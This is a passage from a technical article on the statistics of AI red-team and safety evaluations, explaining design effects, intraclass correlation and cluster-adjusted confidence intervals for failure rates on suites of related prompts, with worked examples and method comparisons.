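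Published figures sometimes obscure the clustering of repeated attempts on one item. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, discusses the model card for Claude 2, an Anthropic model, which counted 4 harmful cases among 328 prompts but sampled five responses per prompt. Since the 4 counts prompts, nobody can work out the failure rate over the 1,640 responses. Kaur also considers experts who attack a model interactively and choose each probe in light of the last reply. A hundred such probes count as one trial, and a second trial means starting again with a different operator or seed and no shared state. (Repeated ratings by an automated judge have the same problem: in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings of one item were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones.)

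Groups are often nested, with several attempts per prompt, several prompts per template and several templates per author. The clusters should then be the groups at the widest level where the builders took a sample and the claim extends beyond that sample. The totals of these groups are independent, and the spread between them reflects any pattern of correlation within them. Narrower clusters miss some of the correlation, such as that between two templates by the same author.

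Which groups to treat as clusters depends on the claim. If the claim covers only prompts by the five people who wrote the suite, the writers are fixed and the templates are the clusters. If it covers prompts by other people with the same brief, the writers are the clusters. The statistical model in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* similarly treats items and prompt wordings as random, so that the result covers others that might have been drawn, but treats temperature and the choice of model as fixed.

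Some groupings cross instead of nesting. In MGSM, for example, every problem appears in all ten languages. To support a claim about these ten languages, the analysis must cluster each problem with its translations. A claim about languages in general would also have to treat the ten languages as a sample, which is a small one.

### Deriving the design effect

Let Yᵢ be 1 if item i fails and 0 if it doesn't. Each Yᵢ has variance σ² = p(1 − p). The variance of a sum is the sum of the variances plus the covariances of all ordered pairs of different items. Two items from the same cluster have covariance ρσ², and two from different clusters have covariance zero. If n items form equal clusters of m, each item has m − 1 partners, which makes n(m − 1) ordered pairs within clusters. The variance of the failure count is therefore

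nσ² + n(m − 1)ρσ² = nσ²[1 + (m − 1)ρ].

Dividing by n² gives the variance of the failure rate, (σ²/n)[1 + (m − 1)ρ]. Independent items would give σ²/n, so the expression in brackets is the design effect. The effective sample size, which is the number of independent items that would give the same variance, is n divided by the design effect.

If ρ is 1, the design effect is m and the effective sample size is the number of clusters. Even a small ρ matters when clusters are large. In Kaur's examples with ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 1.9 for clusters of 10 and 3.4 for clusters of 25. The width of an interval grows roughly with the square root of the design effect, so a design effect of 3.4 makes the interval about 1.8 times as wide.

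### Estimating ρ for model A

Analysis of variance compares the spread between clusters with the spread inside them. Write x_c for the number of failures in template c, X for the total and k for the number of templates. For model A, the squares of the template counts sum to 4² + 4² + 1² + 1² = 34. The mean squares between and within templates are

MSB = (Σx_c²/m − X²/n)/(k − 1) = (3.4 − 0.2)/49 = 0.0653,

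MSW = (X − Σx_c²/m)/(n − k) = (10 − 3.4)/450 = 0.0147.

On average, MSB equals σ²[1 + (m − 1)ρ] and MSW equals σ²(1 − ρ). Solving these two equations for ρ gives the estimate

ρ̂ = (MSB − MSW)/(MSB + (m − 1)MSW) = 0.0506/0.1973 = 0.26.

The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.257 = 3.3, and the effective sample size is 500/3.3, or about 150. The standard error rises from 0.63 to 1.14 points.

A simple count confirms the estimate of ρ. Each of model A's 10 failing prompts has 9 siblings from the same template, which gives 90 pairings. The sibling also failed in 24 of them, or 27%, compared with a failure rate of 2% across all prompts. The share of failing siblings equals p + ρ(1 − p), so it is close to ρ when failures are rare.

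Model B's failures are more concentrated, with 10, 9 and 3 in three templates. The same formulas give ρ = 0.84, a design effect of 8.6 and an effective sample size of 58. ρ therefore depends on both the suite and the model, and one model's value may not fit another. For model C, which never failed, both mean squares are zero, so the formula gives 0/0.

The level of clustering can matter as much as the model. Suppose five people each wrote ten of the templates, and one of them wrote templates 1 to 10. All of model A's failures then fall among that person's 100 prompts. With authors as the clusters, ρ is only 0.09, but m is 100, so the design effect is 10 and the effective sample size is 50. The standard error is 2 points on a failure rate of 2%. This standard error is also a poor estimate because it is based on only five authors. An analysis by template would not have revealed the clustering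 by author.

### Unequal clusters

If clusters differ in size, the derivation still works, but the number of ordered pairs becomes Σm_c(m_c − 1), where m_c is the size of cluster c. The design effect is then

1 + (Σm_c²/n − 1)ρ.

The quantity Σm_c²/n is the size of the cluster that a randomly chosen item belongs to, which exceeds the ordinary average whenever sizes differ. Anglin, following the survey statistician Leslie Kish, calls the ordinary average a reasonable approximation. That holds when sizes are similar. Suppose the 500 prompts came from 10 templates with 30 variants each and 40 templates with 5 variants each. The average size would still be 10, but Σm_c²/n would be 20. With model A's ρ, the design effect would be 5.9, compared with 3.3 from the average. (The analysis of variance also needs an adjusted size. It replaces m with (n − Σm_c²/n)/(k − 1), or 9.8 in this example.)

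### How uncertain ρ is after ten failures

Model A's correlation estimate of 0.26 depends almost entirely on two templates. Without template 1 it falls to 0.22, and without templates 1 and 2 it falls to zero. One additional template with failures on all ten variants would raise the estimate from 0.26 to 0.62 and the design effect to 6.6.

The invented source of "undecided" prompts from earlier illustrates the same problem. Its true ρ is 0.31, and 4% of its templates contain eight risky prompts. About 13% of suites with 50 templates would contain none of these. The estimated ρ would then be at most 0.11, and the evaluator would underestimate both the failure rate and its uncertainty.

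Adding variants to the same 50 templates hardly improves ρ̂, because few templates have any failures. An evaluator with few failures should therefore treat ρ̂ as rough and also try larger values. Results from other models on the same suite can help in choosing those values. Model B's estimate of 0.84 suggests that a design effect well above 3.3 is plausible for these templates.

### Measured values

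In 2024, Miller compared clustered and ordinary standard errors for Anthropic models. The ratio of clustered to ordinary was 3.05 on DROP, 1.10 on RACE-H and 1.88 on MGSM. Squaring each ratio gives a design effect, which can be used with the average cluster size to estimate ρ. The estimate is probably too high for DROP and RACE-H if their passages have unequal numbers of questions. The models are now old, but the figures still show how widely design effects can vary between benchmarks.

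*Who Gets Named* (Żatuchin, 2026) measured the correlation between repeated answers to the same prompt. Four commercial models with web search each answered 120 prompts five times. The prompts included requests for the best estate agent in a city, and the outcome was whether the answer named an individual professional. With 20 answers per prompt, ρ was 0.26, so the 2,400 answers carried as much information as 407 independent ones. The design effect ranged from 2.3 for the Polish market to 8.9 for the Baltic markets, so ρ can vary a lot within a single study. The calculation also pools four models with naming rates from 9% to 38%, so repeated answers from any one model probably agree more than a ρ of 0.26 implies.

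| Test | Clusters | Average cluster size | ρ | Design effect | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, 500 prompts | 50 templates | 10 | 0.26 | 3.3 | 151 |
| DROP, 9,622 questions | 588 passages | 16.4 | 0.54 | 9.3 | about 1,030 |
| RACE-H, 3,498 questions | 1,045 passages | 3.3 | 0.09 | 1.2 | about 2,900 |
| MGSM, 2,500 questions | 250 problems | 10 | 0.28 | 3.5 | about 710 |
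| Żatuchin, 2,400 answers | 120 prompts | 20 | 0.26 | 5.9 | 407 |
| DiagnosticIQ, as published | 118 rules | 44 | 0.90 | about 40 | about 130 |
| DiagnosticIQ, from the spread between rules | 118 rules | 44 | about 0.2 | about 10 | about 500 |

DiagnosticIQ has two rows because its published figures conflict. De Silva and colleagues computed an average ρ of 0.896 across 30 models. If questions from the same rule correlated that strongly, a model would get most rules either entirely right or entirely wrong, but only 7.3% of the combinations of rule and model had an accuracy of exactly 0% or 100%. The accuracies of different rules had a standard deviation of 0.222, which implies a ρ of about 0.2. The published confidence intervals are consistent with the lower figure. They are 3.2 times as wide with the rule as the unit of analysis as they are at the question level, so the variance is about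 10 times as large.

The 0.896 is most likely the reliability of a rule's average score, mρ/(1 + (m − 1)ρ), where ρ is the correlation between single items. This reliability measures how well an average over 44 questions reflects the rule's true difficulty, and it is about 0.9 when ρ is between 0.15 and 0.2. Software often reports both the reliability and ρ as intraclass correlations, so they are easy to confuse. The design-effect formula requires ρ.

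None of these figures measures harmful behaviour. Kaur reviewed nine public disclosures about frontier models and found none that reported the dependence between items. The values in the table therefore show what is possible, and evaluators of a safety suite have to estimate ρ from the suite itself.

### Suites from one generator or author

Evaluators can also have a language model write the test items. *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez et al., 2023) is an early example. The model that writes the items may favour certain topics, phrasings or degrees of directness throughout. If the tested model handles that style well, the measured failure rate will be too low across the whole suite.

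A suite whose prompts all come from one generator is a single cluster at the generator level. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) gives the variance in this case as (σ²/n)[1 + (n − 1)ρ]. As n grows, this approaches ρσ² instead of zero, so the effective sample size cannot exceed 1/ρ. If two prompts from the same generator had a correlation of only 0.05, the suite would be worth at most 20 independent prompts, whether it had 500 prompts or 50,000.

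This ρ can't be estimated from the suite, because the generator's influence is the same for every item and cancels out of every comparison between them. In the analysis of variance, k is 1, so the formula for MSB divides by zero. The correlation between templates from this generator can still be estimated, and an interval based on it is valid for further templates from the same generator. The same is true of a suite written by one human author, or by one team with a common brief.

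With G generators that contribute equal shares, the variance of the overall failure rate is

τ²/G + W.

τ is the standard deviation across generators of the true failure rate on their prompts, and W is the variance from templates and attempts within generators. Only W shrinks when each generator writes more templates. For model A, W is 1.14² when there are 50 templates. If τ were 1 percentage point (an invented figure), the standard errors in percentage points would be as follows.

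| Generators | 500 prompts from 50 templates | 5,000 prompts from 500 templates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.52 | 1.06 |
| 2 | 1.34 | 0.79 |
| 5 | 1.23 | 0.57 |
| 10 | 1.19 | 0.48 |

An analysis that ignored the generator would report 0.36 points for the larger suite, however many generators had written it.

A second generator makes it possible to estimate τ, but only very roughly. If two generators each wrote a very large suite and the failure rates were 1% and 3%, the estimate of τ would be 1.4 points, with a 95% interval of 0.6 to 45 points, assuming normally distributed rates. With three generators, the interval runs from about 0.5 to 6 times the estimate, and with five, from 0.6 to 2.9 times. Two or three generators can therefore reveal a large difference, such as 1% against 15%, but similar results from them don't show that the choice of generator has little effect.

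*How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025) rebuilt a benchmark 32 times from the same articles with different random seeds, and the accuracy of Llama 3 8B had a standard deviation of less than one point. This suggests that the seed had little effect on that model's accuracy, but all 32 versions used the same method and articles, so the result doesn't show how much accuracy would vary if either changed.

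Different language models may also produce correlated test prompts. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that more than 70 models produce similar text, both within and across model families. Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, compared stories by ten models with human stories. The models' stories were consistently more alike, and neither a higher temperature nor instructions about what to avoid changed this much. If the same is true of test prompts, five models may write very similar prompts and miss attacks that people would try, so people should write some of the prompts.

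Direct measurements on test items are scarcer. *DevBench* (2026), a coding benchmark with model-written items, used 36 generation prompts and measured the word overlap between items from the same prompt. The average similarity was 0.094, where 1 means the same mix of words, and *DevBench* concludes that the items are highly distinct. But two items can share few words and still test the same weakness. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* found that prompting for diversity can raise diversity scores while further concentrating the output on already overrepresented teaching practices.

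### Grouping items by text embeddings

Sometimes the evaluator has only the items' texts and no record of where they came from. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The evaluator can then group items with similar lists into clusters.

In *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2026) first tested whether benchmark prompts form such groups. They used the Hopkins statistic, which is near 0.5 for randomly scattered points and near 1 for strongly clustered ones. It was between 0.61 and 0.90 for 15 benchmarks and parts of benchmarks. This is weak evidence, because the statistic compares the prompts with points scattered randomly through the embedding space, and hardly any collection of real sentences would look like that.

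Their method then estimates the success rate of attacks, which is a failure rate for the attacked model, in four steps:

1. Draw a number of clusters S from a broad prior distribution centred on about half the number of prompts.
2. Divide the prompts into S clusters by merging the most similar ones.
3. Give each cluster its own success rate, with a uniform prior, and assume that all its prompts share that rate. Update the rate with the cluster's results.
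4. Average the rates over clusters with equal weights, and weight each draw by how well its clusters explain the results.

The wording thus determines which prompts join first, and the test results influence how many clusters remain.

Llewellyn and colleagues applied this to four sets of attacks from Garak, a vulnerability scanner, on two models with 2.8 billion parameters, and sampled each combination 25 times. Prediction errors fell by 4% to 73%. They treat the number of inferred clusters as the number of independent samples, and there were 1.3 to 5.6 times as many prompts as clusters. This count is conservative because it treats a cluster of ten prompts as one sample even when ρ within the cluster is far below 1.

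Their intervals are nevertheless often narrower than the ordinary ones. For one model and one set of attacks, the ordinary interval for the success rate was 22% to 40%, and theirs was 24% to 28%. Correcting for correlation should normally widen an interval for new prompts. Theirs is narrow because it covers only the average over the clusters already in the suite and doesn't account for other clusters the builders might have written instead. With hand-labelled clusters, the estimate for the same model was 20%, which lies outside both intervals. Weighting clusters equally also changes the target from the rate per prompt to the rate per cluster, and the two can differ widely when cluster sizes do.

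A more basic difficulty is that prompts with similar wording don't necessarily have correlated failures. *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks* (Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues, 2024) recorded which of up to 14 models succeeded on each prompt in four benchmarks. Some prompts had significantly similar patterns of success. Similarity in meaning explained part of this, but the paper considers the models' common failure points the more likely cause. Two prompts about different crimes may both fail because both are framed as fiction, while two nearly identical prompts may get different results because one contains a word that triggers a refusal.

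Another use of embeddings is to remove near-duplicates. *Consistent and Distinctive* (2026) links all pairs of prompts above a similarity threshold and keeps the largest set with no linked pair. This leaves fewer prompts to run, but it doesn't make the remaining failures independent, for the same reason.

Embeddings are most useful for proposing groups, which a person can read and correct. The evaluator can test the groups by estimating ρ with them as clusters, preferably on results from several models. If ρ is well above zero, the groups capture some shared failures. An estimate near zero is inconclusive, because there may be too few failures or the prompts may fail together for a reason the embeddings don't capture.

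## Widening the interval for correlated items

Model A's 10 failures on 500 prompts carry about as much information as 3 failures on 151 independent prompts. The ordinary intervals of roughly 1% to 3.6% are therefore too narrow for a claim about new templates. Methods for widening them range from a small change in the standard error to a full probability model, and differ most in how they treat the uncertainty about ρ.

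### The clustered standard error

The binomial standard error adds up one variance per item. The clustered standard error also adds a term for every pair of items from the same cluster. Bowyer and colleagues, following Miller, write it as

SE² = p̂(1 − p̂)/n + (1/n²) Σ (yᵢ − p̂)(yⱼ − p̂),

where yᵢ is 1 if item i failed and 0 if it didn't, and the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different items in the same cluster. Two failures in one template add a large positive product, and a failure next to a pass subtracts a little. The two terms combine into a simpler expression,

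SE² = (1/n²) Σ (x_c − m_c p̂)²,

in which each cluster contributes the squared gap between its failure count x_c and the count expected from its size m_c.

At a rate of 2%, each of model A's templates should have 0.2 failures. The squared gaps between observed and expected failures are 3.8² for two templates, 0.8² for two others and 0.2² for the remaining 46, for a total of 32. The standard error is √32/500, or 1.13 points, compared with 0.63 for independent items. The clustered Wald interval is 2% ± 2.22 points, or −0.2% to 4.2%.

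This formula works for clusters of any size and doesn't require an estimate of ρ. It still has the Wald interval's main weakness, which is that the interval is too low and too short when the suite happens to miss the risky templates.

### Wilson and Clopper-Pearson with the effective sample size

The Wilson formula gives a better interval when the effective sample size replaces n and the observed rate times the effective sample size, unrounded, replaces x. *A note on Wilson coverage intervals for proportions estimated from complex samples* cites a 1997 paper for this extension. Model A has 3.02 effective failures on 151 effective prompts, so its interval runs from 0.7% to 5.7%.

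The same substitution works for Clopper-Pearson because the parameters of a beta distribution can be fractional. The limits are the 2.5% quantile of Beta(3.02, 149.04) and the 97.5% quantile of Beta(4.02, 148.04), which gives an interval of 0.4% to 5.7%. However, the interval is no longer guaranteed to have at least 95% coverage, because a scaled-down count of clustered failures doesn't follow a binomial distribution and the scaling factor is itself an estimate.

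Survey statisticians have proposed an allowance for that second problem. Franco, Little and colleagues (2018), in *Comparative Study of Confidence Intervals for Proportions in Complex Sample Surveys*, describe a correction that Korn and Graubard suggested in 1998, which multiplies the effective sample size by

(t_{n−1} / t_d)².

Here t is the 97.5% quantile of Student's t distribution, a bell curve with heavier tails than the normal distribution to allow for an estimated variance. The subscript gives the degrees of freedom, and d is the number of clusters minus the number of strata. Strata are the parts of a population that a survey samples separately. In 2015, Dean and Pagano proposed replacing the t quantile in the numerator with 1.96, which shrinks the sample size slightly more.

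A suite drawn as 50 templates from one source has d = 49 and a factor of 0.96, so model A's Clopper-Pearson upper limit rises only from 5.7% to 5.8%. The correction is much larger with few clusters. If five authors wrote the suite and all ten failures fell among one author's prompts, as in the earlier example, d is 4 and the factor is 0.50. This reduces the effective sample size from 50 to 25 and raises the Wilson upper limit from 10.5% to 16.6%.

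Biostatisticians have approached the same problem from data on litters, families and patients. Saha, Miller and Wang (2015), in *A Comparison of Some Approximate Confidence Intervals for a Single Proportion*, invert the score test with the clustered variance p₀(1 − p₀)ξ/n, where ξ is the design effect. The limits are

[x + ξz²/2 ± z√(nξp̂(1 − p̂) + ξ²z²/4)] / (n + ξz²).

Dividing the top and bottom by ξ turns this into the Wilson formula with n/ξ items, so the survey and biomedical versions are the same interval. They can still differ in how they estimate ρ. Saha and colleagues try both analysis of variance and maximum likelihood. For model A, the first gives an estimate of 0.26, and the second gives 0.29 and an interval of 0.7% to 5.9%.

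### The beta-binomial model

All of these intervals treat the estimated design effect as if it were nearly exact. A model for the template counts can estimate the failure rate and the correlation together. The beta-binomial model gives each template its own failure probability, drawn from Beta(dθ, d(1 − θ)), whose mean θ is the failure rate the evaluator wants. The number d controls how similar the templates are. The correlation is ρ = 1/(d + 1), so a small d means most templates fail almost always or almost never.

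One can fit this model without a prior. The profile likelihood interval, which Saha and colleagues also tested, contains every θ for which some value of ρ makes the data nearly as likely as the best fit does. For model A, it runs from about 0.5% to 6.1%.

Bowyer and colleagues use a Bayesian version, with a uniform prior on θ and an exponential prior with mean 1 on d. Their code has four steps:

1. Draw 10,000 pairs of θ and d from the priors.
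2. Weight each pair by the probability it gives to the observed cluster counts.
3. Resample the values of θ in proportion to the weights.
4. Take the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles of the resampled values.

For model A, this method gives an interval of about 0.9% to 7.9%. Its upper limit is higher than those of the other intervals because the method averages over values of ρ that two templates with four failures each can't rule out. Only about 7% of the draws fall inside this interval, so a suite with rare failures needs far more than 10,000 draws.

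The prior on d makes strong clustering likely, with a median ρ of 0.59 and less than one chance in 8,000 that ρ is below 0.1. Replacing it with a uniform prior on ρ changes model A's interval only slightly, to about 0.8% to 7.7%. The choice of prior could matter more in a suite with weak clustering and few clusters.

### Resampling whole templates

The cluster bootstrap draws 50 templates at random, with replacement, from the suite's 50 and keeps all ten results from each template it draws. It computes the failure rate, repeats this thousands of times, and takes the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles of the rates as the ends of the interval. Model A's interval is 0.2% to 4.4%.

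The upper limit is low because every resample is drawn from the same 50 templates, so none can contain a template worse than the worst one in the suite. Only four templates contain failures, and about 1.5% of resamples include none of those four.

| Method, applied to model A | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Wilson, independent items | 1.1% | 3.6% |
| Clustered Wald | −0.2% | 4.2% |
| Cluster bootstrap | 0.2% | 4.4% |
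| Wilson, effective sample size | 0.7% | 5.7% |
| Clopper-Pearson, effective sample size | 0.4% | 5.7% |
| Beta-binomial, profile likelihood | 0.5% | 6.1% |
| Beta-binomial, Bayesian | 0.9% | 7.9% |

### Simulations in biostatistics and survey research

Saha and colleagues compared 15 methods on data simulated from the beta-binomial model. They used six sets of 19 to 100 clusters, ten true rates from 5% to 50%, and correlations of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, and simulated 10,000 data sets for each of the 180 combinations. The median coverage of nominal 95% intervals was 95.0% for the clustered Wilson interval, 94.3% for the clustered Wald interval and 96.5% for the survey version of Clopper-Pearson.

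The combination closest to model A had 50 clusters of about 12 items, a correlation of 0.3 and a true rate of 5%. Coverage was 95.8% for Wilson, 93.3% for Wald and 97.3% for Clopper-Pearson. This combination still had about 7 expected effective failures, more than twice model A's 3. The simulated data also had the variance structure that the Wilson formula assumes.

Franco and colleagues got less favourable results when they simulated 648 survey designs with clusters of up to 7 people, samples of 30 to 280 and true rates of 5%, 10% and 30%. When they computed the design effect directly from the variance between the sampled clusters, every method had too little coverage in clustered designs, especially when the expected number of effective failures was small. When they supplied the true design effect, only the Wald interval still did badly. They concluded that the main problem is uncertainty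 in the effective sample size.

Franco and colleagues then compared Dean and Pagano's correction with a second remedy, which assumes that ρ is the same in all strata and estimates it from the pooled data. Each made the intervals about 7% wider on average. Pooling gave slightly better coverage for the added width, but with clusters of 7 and a high ρ, coverage was often too low with either remedy. They recommend the Wilson interval or the Bayesian interval with a uniform prior, computed from the pooled estimate. Pooling would not help model A, because its suite has a single stratum with equal clusters, where the two estimates of the design effect are nearly equal, at 3.3. Franco and colleagues also left out samples with an estimated variance of zero, which include all samples without failures.

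Bowyer and colleagues repeated their independent-item simulation using small clustered data sets, which they generated from the beta-binomial model. Neither the ordinary nor the clustered normal-approximation interval reached its nominal coverage on small data sets. Only the Bayesian beta-binomial interval reached nominal coverage at every size, and it came close when the true rates followed other distributions or were fixed.

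They report finding "no readily available frequentist methods" for such data, but the survey and biomedical literature describes some. SAS's *The SURVEYFREQ Procedure* offers Wilson, Clopper-Pearson and Jeffreys limits adjusted for the sample design, though its default is still a Wald interval. In R, *svyciprop* computes intervals for proportions from surveys and cites Korn and Graubard as well as Dean and Pagano. The simulation compared the Bayesian interval with Wilson and Clopper-Pearson intervals for independent items, so it doesn't show that the Bayesian interval beats the versions adjusted for clustering. The simulated data also came from the model that the Bayesian interval assumes, and in the tests with fixed rates the values of d still followed its prior.

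### Coverage when few templates fail

Saha and colleagues and Franco and colleagues simulated no true rates below 5%. Bowyer and colleagues drew theirs uniformly between 0 and 1, so only about one in 20 was below 5%. The invented source of "undecided" prompts from the first section adds one case in this range, with a true rate of 2% and a true ρ of 0.31. The distribution of its template counts determines each interval's coverage. The results below are for suites of 50 templates with ten prompts each.

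| Interval | Contains 2% | Lies entirely below 2% | Lies entirely above 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson, independent items | 72% | 14% | 14% |
| Clustered Wald | 83% | 16% | under 1% |
| Wilson, ρ estimated from the suite | 88% | 8% | 4% |
| Wilson, true ρ | 95% | 0% | 5% |

(For the 2.7% of suites with no failures, the third row uses the ordinary Wilson interval, since they give no estimate of ρ.)

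The clustered Wald interval has better coverage than the ordinary Wilson interval, but it more often lies entirely below the true rate, which is the worse error for a safety claim. The Wilson interval with an estimated ρ makes the same error when a suite has at most three failures, all in different templates. The items in such a suite look independent, so the evaluator treats all 500 prompts as separate evidence.

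The same formula has almost exactly the right coverage when it uses the true ρ. The coverage error therefore comes mainly from the estimate of ρ rather than the choice of interval, as Franco and colleagues also found.

### The few-clusters problem

The clustered standard error, the analysis of variance and the cluster bootstrap all use the clusters in the suite to estimate how much clusters vary. A suite with five clusters provides only five observations of that variation, however many prompts each cluster contains. With a single cluster, none of these methods can estimate it.

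When a suite has few clusters, the variance estimate is too low on average, because it measures each cluster's distance from a mean computed from the same clusters. The estimate is also unstable, because a few clusters can look alike by chance.

A correction called CR2 removes the downward bias in the variance estimate under a simple working model of the data. For the plain average of k equal clusters, it multiplies the variance by k/(k − 1), which adds 2% with 50 clusters and 25% with five. A t quantile with k − 1 degrees of freedom then allows for the instability of the variance estimate. With five clusters, the quantile is 2.78 instead of 1.96, and the two changes together make a Wald interval 58% wider.

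The wild cluster bootstrap instead keeps every cluster and randomly flips the sign of each cluster's deviation from the average, to estimate how large an error could arise by chance. With five clusters, only 32 patterns of signs are possible. Qiu notes that both corrections help but still rely on the clusters in the sample.

The number of clusters also overstates how much we can learn from model A's suite. With 50 templates, the corrections have little effect, but the estimate of ρ still depends on two of them. A suite with many clusters has a similar problem to one with few clusters if the model fails in only a handful of them.

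### Borrowing the correlation from other results

If the suite can't give a good estimate of ρ, other data may. Qiu tested this by estimating ρ on one set of results and checking the resulting intervals on another.

For the mathematics test GSM-Symbolic, Qiu had Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, attempt each problem 64 times. The study used 20 variants of each of the 250 templates, which derive from 100 original questions at up to three levels of difficulty. A pilot set took four variants of 40 templates derived from 15 of the questions, and the templates from the other 85 questions formed the held-out set. Qiu repeatedly drew 100 problems from either few or many templates, always with the same mix of difficulty and 16 attempts per problem, and recorded how much the average success rate varied between draws. The study used 20 such splits into pilot and held-out sets, with 1,000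 draws in each split.

The table shows the results for draws from the full pool of templates.

| 100 problems drawn as | Standard deviation of the score | Coverage, ordinary interval | Coverage, template bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 templates × 1 variant | 2.7 points | 99% | 98% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.9 points | 92% | 97% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.6 points | 69% | 93% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.2 points | 51% | 85% |

The bootstrap recovers much of the lost coverage, but coverage is still too low when only ten templates remain. Qiu's alternative multiplies the width of the ordinary interval by √(1 + (m − 1)ρ), where m is the number of variants per template and ρ comes from the pilot. The pilot's median ρ was 0.74, so the factor for ten variants is 2.77. On the held-out draws, this raised coverage from 54% to 93% with ten templates, and coverage was between 93% and 98% across the clustered designs.

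By contrast, Qiu found little correlation between tasks from the same repository in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 software repositories. Using the published results of 129 AI systems, Qiu estimated ρ from 10 chosen at random and tested the estimate on the other 119, with 40 tasks per evaluation. The pilot ρ was 0.037, so two tasks from the same repository give an evaluator almost as much information as two from different ones. Much of the remaining correlation reflected differences in difficulty.

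Large clusters still raised the standard deviation, from 7.1 points for 40 random tasks to 9.0 points for 20 tasks from each of two repositories. Resampling repositories gave coverage of 91% with eight repositories, 82% with four, 53% with two and zero with one, because every resample of a single repository is identical and the interval has no width. Intervals widened with the borrowed ρ had coverage of 94% to 95% in all these designs. Results from three earlier systems predicted the spread nearly as well as results from ten.

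### Drawing from a finite pool

Qiu also tested whether the pilot could predict how much the score's standard deviation would grow. For ten templates on GSM-Symbolic, the design-effect formula √(1 + (m − 1)ρ) predicted a standard deviation 2.77 times that of the design with 100 templates, but the measured ratio was 3.52. The prediction was too low because the formula assumes an unlimited supply of templates, while Qiu drew them without replacement from a limited pool.

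Suppose an evaluator draws t of T available sources, and V of the N problems in each. The variance of the average score is

(1 − t/T)σ_b²/t + (1 − V/N)σ_w²/(tV) + σ_a²/(tV).

σ_b² is the variance between sources, σ_w² the variance between problems in the same source, and σ_a² the noise from a limited number of attempts. The factors in brackets are finite-population corrections. If the evaluator draws every source in the pool, t equals T and the first term disappears, because no source is left that could have changed the score.

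In the design with 100 templates, each draw used 40 of the 85 held-out templates at one level of difficulty and 30 of the 40 at another. This made the design's standard deviation unusually small and the ratio unusually large. With the corrections, the predicted ratio was 3.49. On SWE-bench Verified, omitting the corrections made the predictions 25% to 35% too high.

The right finite-population correction for a safety suite depends on which templates the claim covers. If the claim covers only these 50 templates, t = T, so only the variation between fillings and attempts counts. If it covers all the templates the same authors could write, T has no natural limit and the correction should be left at 1, because applying it would make the interval too narrow. For the same reason, Qiu widened the ordinary intervals by a factor of 2.77 rather than 3.52. The ordinary standard error of about 3.4 points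 contains no finite-population correction, and multiplying it by 2.77 gives 9.4 points, close to the measured 9.2.

### Where the borrowed correction fails

The correction worked for the average success rate per attempt but not for pass@16, the share of problems with at least one success in 16 attempts. Coverage for pass@16 was 85% with 20 templates and 76% with ten. The pilot estimates of ρ for this measure ranged from 0 to 0.61 across the splits, and a larger pilot of 24 questions raised coverage only to 88% and 82%. Qiu suspects that noisy estimates and missing terms in the formula both lowered coverage but can't separate their effects. The safety counterpart of pass@16 is the share of prompts that produce at least one failure when a user keeps trying, so evaluators shouldn't assume the simple correction works for that measure either.

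Pilot results can also come from the same sources as the test they are meant to check. Qiu first split the templates within each level of difficulty, then found that 28 to 37 of the pilot's roughly 35 original questions also appeared in the held-out set at another level. Splitting by original question instead left the main result unchanged but lowered the pass@16 coverage, although the cleaner pilot also had fewer questions.

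The design-effect formula fits whenever a grouping explains some of the variance, so a good fit does not prove that the items in a group have a common source. In a third example, Qiu grouped the 500 mathematics problems in MATH-500 into 35 combinations of subject and difficulty, because the dataset has no record of common sources. In one design, each draw took all its problems from 12 of these groups. Treating the groups as clusters gave a ρ of 0.40 and predicted a ratio of 3.14, close to the measured 2.87, and the correction raised coverage from 58% to 95%. But when every draw had the same mix of subjects and difficulty, uncorrected intervals had 99% coverage.

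In a safety suite, prompts about weapons may fail more often than prompts about copyright, so harm categories will show a positive ρ. If the builders would write 100 prompts for each of these categories in any new version of the suite, the categories are strata, and the variation between them shouldn't widen the interval. The clusters are the templates within each category.

A borrowed ρ must also come from results that resemble the new ones, because ρ depends on the model as well as the suite. Across the SWE-bench systems, ρ mostly ranged from 0.007 to 0.073. Using model B's ρ of 0.84 for model A reduces model A's effective sample size to 58 and gives a Wilson interval of 0.4% to 9.6%. Because a single borrowed value can mislead, it is better to use a value near the top of the range estimated from several similar models.

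### Choosing a method

The choice depends on the number of clusters and on how many of them contain failures. The number of clusters with failures matters more than the total number of failures, because ten failures in one template are little evidence about other templates. The boundaries below are judgements based on the simulations, and a suite just above one is hardly safer than one just below it.

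| Clusters in the suite | Clusters with failures | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| 20 or more | 10 or more | Wilson with the effective sample size, using the suite's own ρ |
| 20 or more | 1 to 9 | The same, then again with a high ρ from similar models; report both |
| 5 to 19 | 1 or more | Wilson with a borrowed ρ; if none exists, the suite's own ρ with the Korn-Graubard correction |
| 1 to 4 | 1 or more | Wilson with a borrowed ρ, or a claim limited to these clusters |
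| Any number | None | A one-sided upper bound with an assumed ρ |

When a safety claim depends on the upper limit, Clopper-Pearson with the same effective sample size is the more cautious choice. The Bayesian beta-binomial interval is a good alternative in the first two rows if the evaluator also tries a second prior on ρ. The clustered Wald interval and the cluster bootstrap are acceptable only in the first row, preferably with many more than ten failing clusters.

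Model A, which had failures in four of 50 templates, belongs in the second row. Its evaluator would report a failure rate of 2% with an interval of 0.7% to 5.7%, and add that the upper limit rises to 9.6% if failures cluster as strongly as model B's.

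## Upper bounds when no failure is observed

Model C failed on none of the 500 prompts, but its failure rate could still be above zero. A model with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would pass all 500 independent prompts 61% of the time. A result with no failures can only rule out failure rates above a certain value, which is the upper bound.

### The rule of three

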